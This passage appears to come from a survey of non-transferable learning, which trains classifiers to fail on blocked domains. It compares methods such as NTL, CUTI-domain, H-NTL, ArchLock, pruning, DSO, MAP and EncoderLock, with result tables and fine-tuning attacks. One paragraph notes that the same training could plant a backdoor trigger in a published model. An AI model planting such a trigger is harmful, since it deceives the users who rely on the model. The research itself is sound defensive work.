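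Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, independently repeated the experiment on nine groups of datasets. They used one type of network throughout and, in most groups, averaged the results over several pairs of domains. Their NTL results on five of the groups are given here.

| Datasets | Permitted, ordinary training | Permitted, NTL | Blocked, ordinary training | Blocked, NTL |
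|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 97.7% | 95.6% | 56.0% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR10 and STL10 | 88.2% | 83.9% | 65.7% | 9.9% |
| VisDA | 86.8% | 82.0% | 37.7% | 10.9% |
| Office-Home | 66.4% | 64.8% | 36.9% | 32.4% |
| DomainNet | 45.6% | 7.6% | 9.9% | 1.4% |

The original findings hold up on the datasets that Wang and colleagues chose, though with a somewhat larger loss of accuracy on the permitted domain. They do not extend to Office-Home and DomainNet, which contain images of many kinds of everyday objects in several visual styles. The network kept most of its accuracy on blocked images in Office-Home and lost most of its accuracy on permitted images in DomainNet. NTL as published in 2021 therefore suits fairly simple classification tasks.

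### Proving ownership with a trigger patch

The permitted and blocked domains can come from the same dataset. For ownership verification, the permitted domain is the owner's normal images and the blocked domain is the same images with a trigger patch added. A network trained with NTL then works normally on the original images but poorly on the patched ones, whereas the patch barely affects an ordinary network. An owner who suspects that a network was stolen can compare its accuracy on images with and without the patch.

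The patch is a faint pattern over the whole picture. The owner adds a fixed amount to the red channel (0 to 255) of every pixel whose row or column number is even, which is three quarters of the pixels. The amount is 20 for MNIST, USPS and SVHN, 80 for CIFAR10, STL10 and the busier digit datasets, and 100 for VisDA. On MNIST, an ordinary classifier scored 99.5% with or without the patch, while one trained with NTL scored 98.9% without it and 10.2% with it.

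Wang and colleagues then tried six ways to remove this behaviour:

- Fine-tuning every layer on permitted images.
- Resetting the last layers to random values before fine-tuning.
- Fine-tuning with learning rates that depend on how much each weight matters to the original task.
- Fine-tuning on a mixture of permitted images and images from similar domains, which the network itself had labelled.
- Training a new watermark into the network, with a small white square in the corner of one training image in 15.
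- Deleting 70% of the weights.

Each fine-tuning attack used 30% of the training set and ran for 200 epochs. The table shows accuracy on patched images. A successful attack would raise this accuracy towards that of the ordinary network.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | NTL | All layers fine-tuned | Last layers reset | Adjusted learning rates | Self-labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 10.2% | 9.9% | 10.4% | 10.9% | 10.8% |
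| MNIST-M | 84.8% | 12.1% | 14.0% | 15.1% | 12.7% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR10 | 81.7% | 14.8% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 15.0% | 14.8% |
| STL10 | 85.0% | 14.9% | 12.4% | 12.7% | 13.0% | 13.9% |
| VisDA | 91.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% | 15.7% | 16.2% | 16.3% |

Overwriting the watermark and deleting weights also failed. Wang and colleagues explain that an ordinary watermark is a set of memorised exceptions, which a network tends to forget as it trains further. NTL instead bases its errors on features that have little to do with the main task. The watermark may also have survived fine-tuning simply because none of those attacks trained the network on a patched image with its correct label, so nothing in the attacker's loss favoured fixing the errors.

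The tests don't show whether a rival could forge an ownership claim, as Fan and colleagues had done with earlier watermarks. A rival might look for another pattern that makes the network fail and present it as the original patch. Wang and colleagues leave the problem of making the patch unique and hard to forge to future work. They also warn that a dishonest developer could use the same training to plant a backdoor, publishing a model that works in ordinary use but fails on images with a chosen trigger.

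### Authorizing data instead of users

Applicability authorization reverses the role of the patch, so the network works only on patched images from the permitted domain. Wang and colleagues build the blocked domain in equal parts from permitted images without the patch, generated images with it, and generated images without it. The generated images stand in for all other data someone might try the network on.

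| Permitted domain, with patch | Accuracy there | Same images, no patch | Other domains, with patch | Other domains, no patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.5% | 11.6% | 13.7% | 12.6% |
| MNIST-M | 90.6% | 25.6% | 24.8% | 11.9% |
| CIFAR10 | 85.9% | 11.5% | 42.3% | 13.5% |
| STL10 | 85.0% | 12.1% | 20.7% | 11.7% |
| VisDA training set | 93.2% | 20.9% | 22.5% | 17.3% |

The other domains are the remaining digit sets (averaged) for the two digit rows, the opposite photograph set for CIFAR10 and STL10, and the validation set for VisDA. The fourth column matters most for the problem that key-based locks could not solve. The patch is itself a kind of key, and it is easy to copy because anyone who learns it can add it to any image. But a leaked patch should make the network work only on the kind of data the owner chose. In the earlier example of the recommendation system, a customer who put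 the adults' patch on teenagers' records should still get poor results.

The method works well for most of the pairs, but in some the network keeps some accuracy on the other dataset. A CIFAR10 network scored 42.3% on patched STL10 photographs, and an MNIST-M network scored 42.7% on patched MNIST digits, the highest figure among the digit tests. Wang and colleagues argue that accuracy this low will discourage unauthorized use. That is plausible for a commercial product, though someone with a harmful purpose might accept lower accuracy. Ding and colleagues later broadened the term "non-transferable learning" to cover unauthorized transfer learning, in which someone trains the network further to adapt it to other data.

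### Fine-tuning on the blocked domain

Wang and colleagues did not test an attacker who fine-tunes on correctly labelled images from the blocked domain. Their removal attacks used permitted images, sometimes with additional images labelled by the protected network. This limit is reasonable for proving ownership, because a thief who doesn't know the patch cannot make patched training images. But it leaves out the obvious attacker when the goal is restricting which data the classifier works on, since someone who wants to use a digit classifier on house numbers presumably has some and can label a few hundred by hand.

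The loss also gives no strong reason to expect resistance to fine-tuning. It rewards the network for misclassifying blocked images and for moving their features away from those of permitted images. It doesn't directly require the features of different blocked classes to overlap, so they may still distinguish blocked images of cats from blocked images of trucks. If they do, an attacker only has to retrain the last layers to match the new positions of the classes.

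Deng and colleagues, who brought an NTL model back to 84.4% accuracy by fine-tuning all of it, also tested the weaker attack of resetting the last layer and training only that layer. After 20 epochs on the blocked CIFAR-10, the NTL model reached 56.2% and the original model reached 44.5%. In this test, the NTL model's features were more useful for the blocked task than the original model's. NTL slowed down an attacker who kept the last layer and updated every weight. After one epoch, the NTL model's accuracy was 11.7%, against 42.8% for the original model. By the fifth epoch, the NTL model had reached 72.5%, already above the 59.5% of a network trained from scratch.

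Hong and colleagues found more resistance when the attacker had only a tenth of the training data. The best of their four fine-tuning attacks raised an NTL model's accuracy on the blocked photographs from 9.9% to 37.8% but ruined its accuracy on permitted ones. Retraining only the last layer did not help. The two studies used different networks, datasets and amounts of data, so it is unclear which of these explains the gap. A later attack, in *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile* (2024), restored much of the accuracy on blocked data using only a small amount of permitted data.

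## Stronger ways to block a known domain, 2022–2024

Wang and colleagues' 2021 loss needs labels for the blocked domain and works poorly on varied photographs, and there is no strong reason to expect models trained with it to resist fine-tuning. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers tried to fix these problems for defenders who have data from the blocked domain. Most changed the training loss, and two groups also changed the network's structure.

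### Maximising error or fitting a wrong target

In their 2025 survey, Hong and colleagues describe two ways of spoiling a model's outputs on blocked data. An untargeted method maximises the error against the true labels, as NTL does. A targeted method trains the model to give a wrong answer chosen in advance, so the defender minimises a loss in the usual way.

Maximising the cross-entropy loss on blocked images keeps changing a model's weights even after the model is as wrong as the defender needs. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives the right class a probability of 0.01% on a blocked image. A network computes a score for each class and then converts the scores to probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to the right class's score is that class's probability minus 1, here −0.9999, which is close to its maximum size of 1. Maximising the loss therefore keeps pushing the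 score down, and this moves weights that the permitted domain also uses. If the defender instead trains the same model towards the wrong class, the loss and the size of its gradient are both about 0.0001, so blocked images have almost no further effect on training.

Capping the maximised loss, as NTL does, also keeps it from growing without limit, but the defender has to choose the cap's value. Ding and colleagues, who use a capped loss in their pruning method, found that this value was critical to stable training. The survey concludes that untargeted methods may fail to converge and that targeted ones always converge better.

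Better convergence does not guarantee better resistance to fine-tuning. DSO, a 2023 method, can train a model to output the label after the correct one, so that it classifies a 3 as a 4. An attacker could repair such a model by renaming its outputs. Maximising the error can leave the same weakness if the model reaches a high loss by swapping classes.

### Blocking text without labels

Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification*, removed the need for blocked-domain labels. Their method, UNTL, has no term for the model's answers on blocked text. It only pushes the two domains' features apart:

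L = L_CE − λ·min(c, MMD) + β·L_DC

L_CE is the ordinary classification loss on permitted text. The second term rewards a larger maximum mean discrepancy between the two domains' features, up to a cap c. L_DC is the loss of an extra classifier that predicts from the features which domain a text came from. Training lowers this loss, which makes the domain easier to identify from the features. λ and β weight the terms.

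The discrepancy term can increase the average distance between domains without separating them cleanly, and the domain classifier compensates for this. With both terms, the models averaged 77.4% accuracy on permitted text and 35.3% on blocked text. Removing the domain classifier lowered permitted accuracy to 74.0%, and removing the discrepancy term raised blocked accuracy to 43.1%.

Zeng and Lu justify the approach with a bound from domain adaptation theory. The error on the blocked domain is at most the error on the permitted domain, plus half a measure of the distance between the domains, plus a constant. UNTL increases this distance, which raises the bound. But a higher bound doesn't guarantee a higher error, so the evidence for UNTL comes from the experiments.

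Zeng and Lu's experiments used MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that a model must label as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They treated its five genres (fiction, government documents, telephone conversations, travel writing and articles from the magazine *Slate*) as separate domains and fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained language model with about 109 million weights. Models with ordinary training on one genre averaged 75.0% accuracy on the other four. UNTL reduced this to 35.3%, close to the 33.3% that guessing gives, while average accuracy on the permitted genre fell from 78.3% to 77.4%. The original NTL loss, which uses labels from the blocked genre, reduced blocked accuracy to 34.9%, so the labels made little difference here.

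The model's accuracy on blocked texts is low because it tends to give them all the same label. Zeng and Lu point out that accuracy can then be misleading, because the model would seem to work well if nearly all the blocked texts had that label.

They also wanted owners to be able to reopen the blocked domain for some customers. Their example is an application whose members may use all the data while ordinary users may not, which would otherwise require two models. They tried two kinds of secret key:

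- A fixed sentence in front of each input: "Here this a password key messages, Do not tell others." The mistakes are deliberate. Training treats blocked text with this sentence as a third domain and pulls its features towards those of permitted text, while pushing plain blocked text away.
- An adapter, which is a small network of about 99,000 weights that adjusts the representation of each input before BERT processes it.

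The sentence raised average accuracy on blocked text from 36.0% to 69.7% but lowered accuracy on permitted text by about five points. The adapter raised average accuracy on blocked text from 36.1% to 74.4%, almost the level of ordinary training, without lowering accuracy on permitted text.

Zeng and Lu did not test UNTL against fine-tuning. Their adapter suggests a possible attack, since it restored performance on the blocked genres by adding less than 0.1% more weights to the model. They trained the adapter together with the model, so this doesn't prove that an outsider with labelled text could build one afterwards, but it shows that the locked network can still perform the blocked task with an adapter.

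### An isolation domain between the two

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Barrier*, returned to images and criticised NTL's use of the discrepancy. They argued that the discrepancy overlooks outliers because it compares averages over limited samples, and that it reduces accuracy on the permitted domain because it ignores class labels. Their method, CUTI-domain (compact un-transferable isolation domain), creates a third set of features between the permitted and blocked domains, then trains the network to fail on it.

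The method divides features into a shared part and a private part. The shared part describes content common to both domains, such as the shape of a digit. The private part describes style, such as texture, brightness and background, which differs between the domains. For each channel in a layer, the method represents style by the mean μ and the spread σ of the values.

To create the isolation domain, the network processes a permitted and a blocked image side by side. After each of its five blocks of layers, it gives the blocked image's features f the style of the permitted image:

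f ← f × Conv(σ) + Conv(μ)

Conv is a small learned layer, which this example omits for simplicity. If one channel has the values −1 and 1 for the blocked image, and the permitted image has a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.5 in that channel, the new values are 1.5 and 2.5. The channel now has the permitted image's mean and spread, but the second value is still higher, so the pattern that carries the content survives.

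Training alternates between two losses, switching after each pass through the data. Both lower the error on permitted images, but one raises it on the isolation domain and the other raises it on the original blocked images. The isolation features keep the blocked images' labels but resemble permitted features in style, so training the network to fail on them should narrow the range of images on which it works.

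Both losses are untargeted. The formula in *Model Barrier* has no cap, although Ding and colleagues say that NTL and CUTI-domain both usually cap the loss.

Across 12 pairs of digit datasets, accuracy on the blocked domain fell by an average of 55.9 points, to 8.1%, and accuracy on the permitted domain fell by 0.13 points. The paper compares these with falls of 46.5 and 1.3 points for NTL, which it calculated from the 2021 results. The larger fall on blocked data is weak evidence of improvement, because the ordinary classifiers in the two papers started from different levels. An ordinary MNIST classifier scored 98.0% on USPS in the newer tests and 86.4% in the older ones. NTL had also already reduced accuracy on blocked digits to roughly 10%, the level expected from guessing, so it could fall little further. The smaller loss on permitted data is a more meaningful improvement, though it also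 comes from comparing different sets of classifiers.

In the 2025 benchmark that accompanies their survey, Hong and colleagues found that CUTI-domain had the best average result of five methods before any attack. In tests reported with their pruning method, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned it on blocked data, and it did much worse.

### Fitting the blocked domain to its style

A network can separate two domains by relying on the wrong features, such as the background. *Improving Non-Transferable Representation Learning by Harnessing Content and Style* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a wildlife park that wants to stop a zoo from using its classifier for camels and sheep. In the park's photographs, camels usually stand in desert and sheep on grass. If training only pushes the two domains apart, the classifier may learn to identify camels by the desert. It then fails at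 the zoo, as intended, but it may also fail on a park camel standing on grass.

They tested this with the digits 0 and 1. In the permitted domain, MNIST, they coloured every 0 red and every 1 green, and they left the blocked USPS digits unchanged. NTL and their own method, H-NTL, both scored 100% on permitted digits and about 50%, or chance, on blocked ones. When they turned the permitted digits white, NTL's accuracy fell to 49.2% and H-NTL's only to 97.2%. NTL had evidently learned the colours. They did not include an ordinarily trained classifier, which might have learned the colours too, so the test doesn't show that NTL's loss caused the problem.

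H-NTL first learns to separate content from style, using a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and rebuilds the images from them. One encoder produces a content code, from which a classifier must predict the label, and a second encoder produces a style code, from which another classifier must predict the domain. A decoder must rebuild the image from both codes. Images of the same class therefore get similar content codes whichever domain they come from, and images from the same domain get similar style codes.

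The second stage trains the model that the owner will release. The autoencoder is now frozen, and the released model f learns to copy two sets of scores:

- On a permitted image, f copies the label classifier's scores for the content code.
- On a blocked image, f copies the same label classifier's scores for the style code.

The loss is the squared difference between f's scores and these targets. H-NTL is therefore a targeted method, and its loss reaches its minimum of zero when the scores match the targets exactly. The wrong target is the label classifier's output for an image's style, which should have little to do with the true label if style and class are only weakly related in the blocked domain. If the zoo also kept all its camels on sand, the style code would help to identify them.

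The table compares the methods on five tasks, with averages over three runs. The pixel sizes give the width and height of the images.

| Permitted → blocked | Permitted, ordinary | Permitted, NTL | Permitted, H-NTL | Blocked, ordinary | Blocked, NTL | Blocked, H-NTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-M → MNIST, 32 pixels | 94.3% | 88.3% | 93.1% | 97.5% | 8.5% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR10 → STL10, 32 pixels | 81.1% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 61.6% | 49.6% | 28.1% |
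| CIFAR10 → STL10, 64 pixels | 86.6% | 86.5% | 87.6% | 67.6% | 9.9% | 9.6% |
| VisDA training → validation, 64 pixels | 93.4% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 35.6% | 8.5% | 8.2% |
| Office-Home products → clip art, 64 pixels | 75.6% | 74.1% | 76.4% | 31.6% | 22.3% | 6.7% |

H-NTL's advantage is largest on small photographs and on Office-Home, which has 65 classes. Part of the gap on Office-Home may exist because NTL ran with its published settings, which its developers had chosen for other datasets. H-NTL's result depends on the style target. When the researchers removed it, accuracy on the blocked STL10 images at 64 pixels rose to 72.4%, higher than with ordinary training.

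The Office-Home result did not hold up well in the 2025 benchmark, although two of H-NTL's developers worked on that study. Averaged over several Office-Home pairs, H-NTL lost 15 points of accuracy on the permitted domain.

### Searching for architectures that transfer badly

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but normally leaves its architecture alone. Zhou, Ren and Xu (2024), in *ArchLock*, therefore looked for architectures that suit the permitted task and do badly on the blocked one. They chose the architecture a that minimises

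L_S(a, best weights for S) − β × L_T(a, best weights for T)

Here S is the permitted task, T is the blocked task and β balances the two. With several blocked tasks, the second term becomes a sum. The formula assumes that the attacker will find the best weights for T, whereas NTL accounts only for the weights that the owner releases. The formula also maximises the error on T, but it searches a fixed list of architectures, each with a finite error, so the runaway training that can affect untargeted losses doesn't arise.

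ArchLock estimates which of two architectures is better, because training every candidate would take too long. A small network makes the comparison. Its training labels came from a majority vote among seven quick measurements of untrained architectures, such as the size of their gradients.

ArchLock then runs an evolutionary search, which repeatedly makes small changes to a good architecture and keeps the results. Each candidate's score is its rank on the blocked task minus twice its rank on the permitted one, where rank 1 is best. An architecture that ranks 3rd on the permitted task and 40th on the blocked one scores 34, so it beats one that ranks 1st and 10th, which scores 8. When the owner does not know the blocked task, ArchLock can use simulated tasks instead.

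According to its abstract, ArchLock reduces transferability by up to 30% and 50% on two collections of architectures. These are drops in an architecture's rank among all candidates, and the drops in accuracy are smaller. The table gives results from the first collection, with CIFAR-100 as the permitted task. The percentile is the share of architectures that the chosen one beats.

| Task | Search for CIFAR-100 only | ArchLock |
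|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (permitted) | 73.3%, percentile 99.99 | 71.2%, percentile 99.07 |
| CIFAR-10 (blocked) | 91.2%, percentile 99.91 | 89.1%, percentile 84.47 |
| ImageNet-16-120 (blocked) | 46.5%, percentile 99.84 | 37.3%, percentile 54.84 |

ImageNet-16-120 is a set of tiny photographs in 120 classes. On CIFAR-10, the attacker loses only about as much accuracy as the owner does. The effect on rank was larger in the second collection, which covers seven vision tasks. When predicting room layouts was the permitted task, the average percentile on the other six fell from 88 to 36, while the percentile on room layouts stayed near 99.8.

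ArchLock's tests measure how well each architecture does after training on the blocked task, but not how much an attacker gains by starting from the owner's weights, which is the usual reason to steal a model. An attacker willing to train from scratch can choose a better architecture, so ArchLock limits only attackers who want to reuse the owner's weights. It can be combined with a method that protects those weights.

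### Removing weights under a Fisher penalty

Ding and colleagues designed non-transferable pruning for an attacker who has all the weights and some labelled blocked data. Their loss has three terms. The first is the ordinary loss on permitted data, and the second is a capped reward for errors on blocked data. The third addresses swapped classes directly by pushing the blocked classes together in the features. It uses a ratio from Fisher discriminant analysis, a classical way to measure how well groups separate:

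R = γ × (sum of distances from each class's centre to the average centre) ÷ (sum of distances from each example to its class's centre)

The factor γ sets the weight of the penalty. In a simple example, γ is 1, there are two classes with two examples each, and each feature is a single number. If the class centres are at 0 and 4 and each example is 1 away from its centre, the ratio is (2 + 2) ÷ 4 = 1. If training moves the centres to 1.9 and 2.1 and spreads the examples to 2 away, the ratio is 0.2 ÷ 8 = 0.025. The classes then overlap so heavily that retraining the last layer would not separate them well. The ratio can't fall below zero, so this part of the loss has an end point, unlike the errors on blocked data.

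Ding and colleagues prove that, for two classes of equal size, some network can bring the ratio to zero and make the classes indistinguishable. The proof pairs each example of one class with an example of the other and gives both the same features. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a network, or that the classes will stay mixed once an attacker updates the whole network.

Pruning, which sets weights to zero, is meant to make the change harder to undo. In a first test, the researchers removed the smallest weights from a digit classifier. Heavy pruning made it transfer less well but badly damaged its accuracy on permitted data, and light pruning sometimes made it transfer better. They therefore combined pruning with the three-part loss, using a procedure that repeats three steps:

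1. Update the weights to lower the loss while keeping them close to a second, sparse copy.
2. Update the copy by moving every value towards zero and setting the small ones to exactly zero. With a threshold of 0.1, a value of 0.35 becomes 0.25 and a value of 0.06 becomes 0.
3. Add the remaining difference between the weights and the copy to a running total, which pulls the two together in the next round.

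The procedure stops when the loss settles or when enough weights are zero, by default up to 99%. It used 10% of the data from each domain.

### The area between two learning curves

An attacker's accuracy after fine-tuning depends on how much data the attacker has, so Ding and colleagues fine-tune the protected model on blocked datasets of many sizes. They plot its accuracy against the number of examples, on a logarithmic scale, and do the same for a new network trained from scratch on the same examples. Their metric, the area under the sample-wise learning curve (SLC-AUC), is the area under the protected model's curve minus the area under the new network's curve. A positive value means the released weights help the attacker, and a negative value means the attacker would do better to train from scratch.

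The paper reports an average of −0.54 for pruned models. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and the sample sizes span three powers of ten, the fine-tuned model would be, on average, 18 percentage points less accurate than the one trained from scratch. A different logarithm base or range of sample sizes would give a different number for the same models, so the sign is more informative than the size. The attacker can always train from scratch, so −0.1 is as good for the defender as −0.54.

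Results also vary between pairs of datasets. On VGG-11, an image classifier, the results for 20 pairs of digit datasets average about −0.40, so the −0.54 average must cover a different set of pairs. Four of the 20 results are above zero. The two highest, 0.50 and 0.51, are for transfer between house numbers and synthetic digits, which look alike. On the same 20 pairs, NTL averages about 1.04 and CUTI-domain 1.27, and every value for both is positive, so neither method removed the advantage of starting from the released weights.

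These figures account for full fine-tuning, but they come from one recipe of 30 epochs with the Adam optimizer and an initial learning rate of 0.001. The researchers tried other settings on one pair, with MNIST permitted and USPS blocked, and gave the attacker 10% of the data. The table shows the attacker's accuracy.

| Weights updated | Learning rate | NTL | CUTI-domain | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
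| All | 0.001 | 79% | 56% | 29% |
| All | 0.0001 | 73% | 95% | 32% |
| All | 0.00001 | 60% | 96% | 21% |
| Last layer only | 0.001 | 79% | 18% | 28% |
| Last layer only | 0.0001 | 69% | 73% | 25% |
| Last layer only | 0.00001 | 26% | 7% | 13% |

Testing CUTI-domain at only one fine-tuning setting can be misleading. An attacker who retrained only the last layer at a learning rate of 0.001 would have reached 18%, while one who updated every weight at a learning rate of 0.00001 would have reached 96%. Pruning held the attacker to 32% or less at all six settings.

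The method was less successful on harder data and on other kinds of model. The researchers tested it on two sets of ten classes of ImageNet photographs, one of varied objects and one of dog breeds. With objects permitted and dogs blocked, accuracy on the dogs was 43.7%, compared with 64.8% for an ordinary model trained on them, and accuracy on the objects fell only from 83.3% to 81.7%. With the roles reversed, accuracy on the objects was still 68.7%, and accuracy on the dogs fell from 64.8% to 58.6%. Networks that had learned from unlabelled images also kept more of their ability to separate the blocked classes.

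The 2025 benchmark does not include pruning, UNTL or ArchLock, and the results given here for those three methods come from the researchers who developed them.

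## Blocking domains for which the defender has no data

CUTI-domain, H-NTL and non-transferable pruning, as described so far, all need samples of the data that the owner wants to block, and the owner often has none. Someone who publishes a vision model may foresee that a weapons maker could adapt it, but will not have the weapons maker's photographs. Providers usually define misuse in words rather than with example data. *Probe-Me-Not* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenAI's ban on using its services for "any illegal, harmful, or abusive activity", which is too vague to turn directly into training data.

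An owner without samples from the blocked domain can treat everything outside the permitted domain as blocked and train against substitutes made from the permitted data, which is called the source-only setting. Alternatively, the owner can describe the blocked domain and generate samples from the description.

### Generating neighbours of the permitted data

The source-only version of NTL, which Wang and colleagues published with the original method, uses a generative adversarial network. This is a pair of networks in which a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Here the generator takes random noise and a label, so it can produce a 3 on request, and the discriminator also predicts each image's label. Once the generator imitates the permitted images well, Wang and colleagues freeze the discriminator and train the generator to move away from them:

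L = −min(d, MMD) + cross-entropy

MMD is the discrepancy between the features of real and generated images, and d is a chosen distance. If d is 0.3, the generator is rewarded for increasing the discrepancy up to 0.3 but not beyond. The cross-entropy term keeps the labels recognisable, so that a generated 3 still looks like a 3.

Repeating this for different values of d might only produce images that differ from the originals in the same way, because training follows the steepest gradient each time. Wang and colleagues therefore make several copies of the generator and freeze a different amount of each, freezing the first part of the network in one copy, the first two parts in the next, and so on. Each copy gives a different "direction". They use four directions and five values of d, from 0.1 to 0.5, to produce 20 sets of images. They then train with the ordinary NTL loss, using all 20 sets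 as the blocked domain.

In the original tests, the generated images worked almost as well as real ones. The table gives average accuracy on the four digit datasets other than the permitted one.

| Permitted digits | Ordinary training | NTL with real blocked images | Source-only NTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 53.2% | 11.6% | 14.8% |
| USPS | 45.1% | 9.0% | 7.9% |
| SVHN | 52.7% | 11.4% | 11.3% |
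| MNIST-M | 67.6% | 13.7% | 12.6% |
| SYN-D | 52.0% | 9.6% | 20.2% |

Source-only training reduced accuracy on the permitted digits by at most 2.2 points. It blocked least effectively for a network trained on synthetic digits (SYN-D), which still recognised 39.2% of MNIST digits, compared with 10.7% when the owner had MNIST images to train with.

*Domain Specified Optimization for Deployment Authorization* (Wang, Chi and colleagues, 2023) ran the original code on the same type of network and reported much less favourable results. With MNIST permitted, accuracy on USPS was 71.1%, compared with 13.8% in the 2021 paper. With USPS permitted, accuracy on MNIST was 72.9% instead of 6.7%. The results were similar for only some pairs. With MNIST-M permitted, for example, accuracy on USPS was 13.4% in the new test and 7.8% in the old one. Both tests left out the authorization patch, so it doesn't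 explain the difference. Although the new test came from researchers proposing a competing method, it is a reason to doubt that generated neighbours block real datasets as reliably as the first results suggested.

### Changing the style of real images

CUTI-domain and H-NTL have source-only versions that change the style of permitted images but keep their content. According to a survey by Hong and colleagues, CUTI-domain again changes each channel's mean and spread, using random noise to vary the styles. It trains against these images and those from NTL's generator.

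H-NTL uses strong image augmentation to create a substitute for the blocked domain. It blurs, sharpens or solarizes the permitted photographs (solarizing inverts the brightest pixels). This needs no generator and takes little compute, but the defender has to guess which kinds of change matter. A model that learns to fail on blurred photographs may also fail for a legitimate user with a dirty lens. Blurring also does not imitate the ways a cartoon of a camel differs from a photograph. The survey's benchmark does not show how well these substitutes work, because it pairs domains that the defender knows.

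### Reweighting the permitted data

DSO (domain-specified optimization), a 2023 method, adapts distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model to do well on every distribution close to its training data. DSO instead trains the model, without generating images, to do well on the permitted data and badly on the distributions around it.

A nearby distribution here consists of the same permitted images, weighted differently. DSO searches for the weighting under which the model's outputs are furthest from deliberately wrong labels, then trains the model towards those labels.

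Suppose a batch has two images whose losses against the wrong labels are 6 and 2, so their average is 4 with equal weights. DSO measures a shift by averaging (t − 1)²/2 over the images, where t is an image's new weight divided by its old one. If the largest shift allowed is 0.125, the weighting with the highest average loss gives the images 75% and 25%, which raises the average to 5. DSO multiplies this loss by the shift when the shift is at most 0.2, and by 1 when it is larger. The extra term is 0.125 × 5 = 0.625, and it shrinks to zero as the weighting approaches the original.

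Reweighting cannot produce anything that the permitted data lacks. If every permitted digit is black and white, no reweighting can produce a coloured house number. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other distance measures would allow new images, but say that those measures remain hard to compute. They also prove that the damage extends beyond the nearby distributions, but the proof assumes that the blocked domain covers the same images as the permitted one and labels them the same way. Different datasets don't meet this assumption, so the case for DSO on real data depends on experiments.

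Another version, for defenders who have unlabelled images from the blocked domains, trains the model towards altered copies of its own predictions on those images. The table shows the average fall in accuracy on the blocked domains, compared with an ordinary model.

| Permitted domain | Source-only NTL | DSO | DSO with unlabelled blocked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15.5% | 19.5% | 45.5% |
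| SVHN | 6.8% | 17.8% | 57.3% |
| STL10 | 11.0% | 25.0% | 51.0% |
| VisDA, real photographs | 6.0% | 28.0% | 72.0% |
| Office-31, webcam photographs | 21.5% | 64.5% | 94.0% |

DSO did better than source-only NTL on nearly every dataset, and accuracy on the permitted data fell by 3% or less. But having the blocked images, even without labels, usually at least doubled the effect. On Office-31, a set of images of office objects, an ordinary model trained on DSLR photographs scored 96.2% on the blocked webcam photographs. DSO reduced this to 40.1% without any webcam images. The version that uses unlabelled blocked images reduced it to 36.9% with a fifth of the webcam images, 23.6% with two fifths and 4.8% with all of them.

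Wang and colleagues also selected 16 difficult cases, in which an ordinary model scored more than 80% on the blocked domain, and counted a method as successful if it reduced that accuracy below 70%. DSO succeeded in 15 cases and source-only NTL in 4. The threshold is generous, since three of DSO's successes on digits left accuracy between 68% and 70%, which someone who wanted to use the model might well accept.

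### Protecting a model without its training data

Sometimes the defender also lacks the permitted data, for example because privacy rules keep the training images with a customer. *MAP* (Peng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) starts with only a trained model, or with the model and some unlabelled images from the blocked domain.

MAP (mask pruning) is based on the hypothesis that a trained network contains some weights that matter mainly for other domains, so deleting them would reduce transfer without harming the original task. It keeps every weight at its trained value and learns a mask of zeros and ones marking which weights to delete. When the defender has labelled images from both domains, MAP learns the mask by minimising a capped loss similar to NTL's.

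Without permitted images, MAP generates stand-ins from the model itself. One generator learns to make images that the model classifies confidently and that strongly activate its features, on the assumption that such images resemble the training data. Another generator keeps a record of earlier images by reproducing them. For unlabelled blocked images, MAP uses the model's own predictions as labels. When confidence is low, MAP averages the model's predictions over several altered copies of the image.

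If the defender also has no images from the blocked domains, a third generator changes the style of the stand-ins while keeping their classes distinct. Freezing successive parts of the generator, as in NTL, produces different kinds of change. The table shows the relative fall in accuracy, averaged over four digit datasets.

| What the defender has | Fall on permitted digits | Fall on blocked digits |
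|---|---|---|
| Labelled images from both domains | −0.3% (a slight rise) | 81.1% |
| Unlabelled blocked images only | 8.8% | 35.9% |
| No images | 5.7% | 20.9% |

The protection gets much weaker each time the defender has less data. When the defender had no images, a model trained on USPS still scored 83.8% on MNIST, down from 89.4%. A model trained on house numbers lost almost as much of its accuracy on the permitted digits (16.6%) as on the blocked ones (18.2%).

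Peng and colleagues score each method by dividing the relative fall in performance on permitted data by the relative fall on blocked data, so lower scores are better. A weak defence can score well if it barely affects permitted data. The USPS model lost only 10.3% on the blocked digits, but it gets an excellent 0.03 because it lost just 0.3% on its own.

The older methods, NTL and CUTI-domain, did worse without permitted data. When Peng and colleagues gave them the same generated stand-ins for real permitted images, accuracy on the permitted digits fell by 68.9% with NTL and 87.4% with CUTI-domain. They attribute MAP's advantage to its mask, which deletes weights and cannot overwrite what the remaining ones have learned. Neither the MAP paper nor the DSO paper tests whether fine-tuning on blocked data would undo the protection.

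### EncoderLock: choosing which weights to change

EncoderLock, the method in *Probe-Me-Not*, does assume that the attacker trains something. Ding and colleagues designed it to protect an encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into features. Companies such as OpenAI and Clarifai sell access to encoders. A customer sends in data, receives features and trains a small classifier, or head, on them. This is called probing, and it leaves the encoder unchanged.

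In EncoderLock's threat model, the attacker has about 10% of the blocked data and can choose any head, optimizer and learning rate, but cannot see or change the encoder's weights. The owner cannot see what the attacker is doing. The owner may have labelled blocked images, unlabelled ones or only a theme such as "military vehicles", and EncoderLock has a version for each case.

All three versions change only a few weights. In each round, the method computes how strongly each weight affects the loss (its gradient) on a batch of blocked images and on a batch of permitted ones, then divides the first gradient by the second. A weight with gradients of 0.02 on blocked images and 0.001 on permitted images scores 20. A weight with gradients of 0.5 and 0.4 matters more to the blocked task but scores 1.25, because changing it would also damage the permitted task. The version for labelled data adds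 the 100 highest-scoring weights to its list in each round, for up to 100 rounds. In tests on digits with two kinds of network, it changed less than 0.08% of the weights on average.

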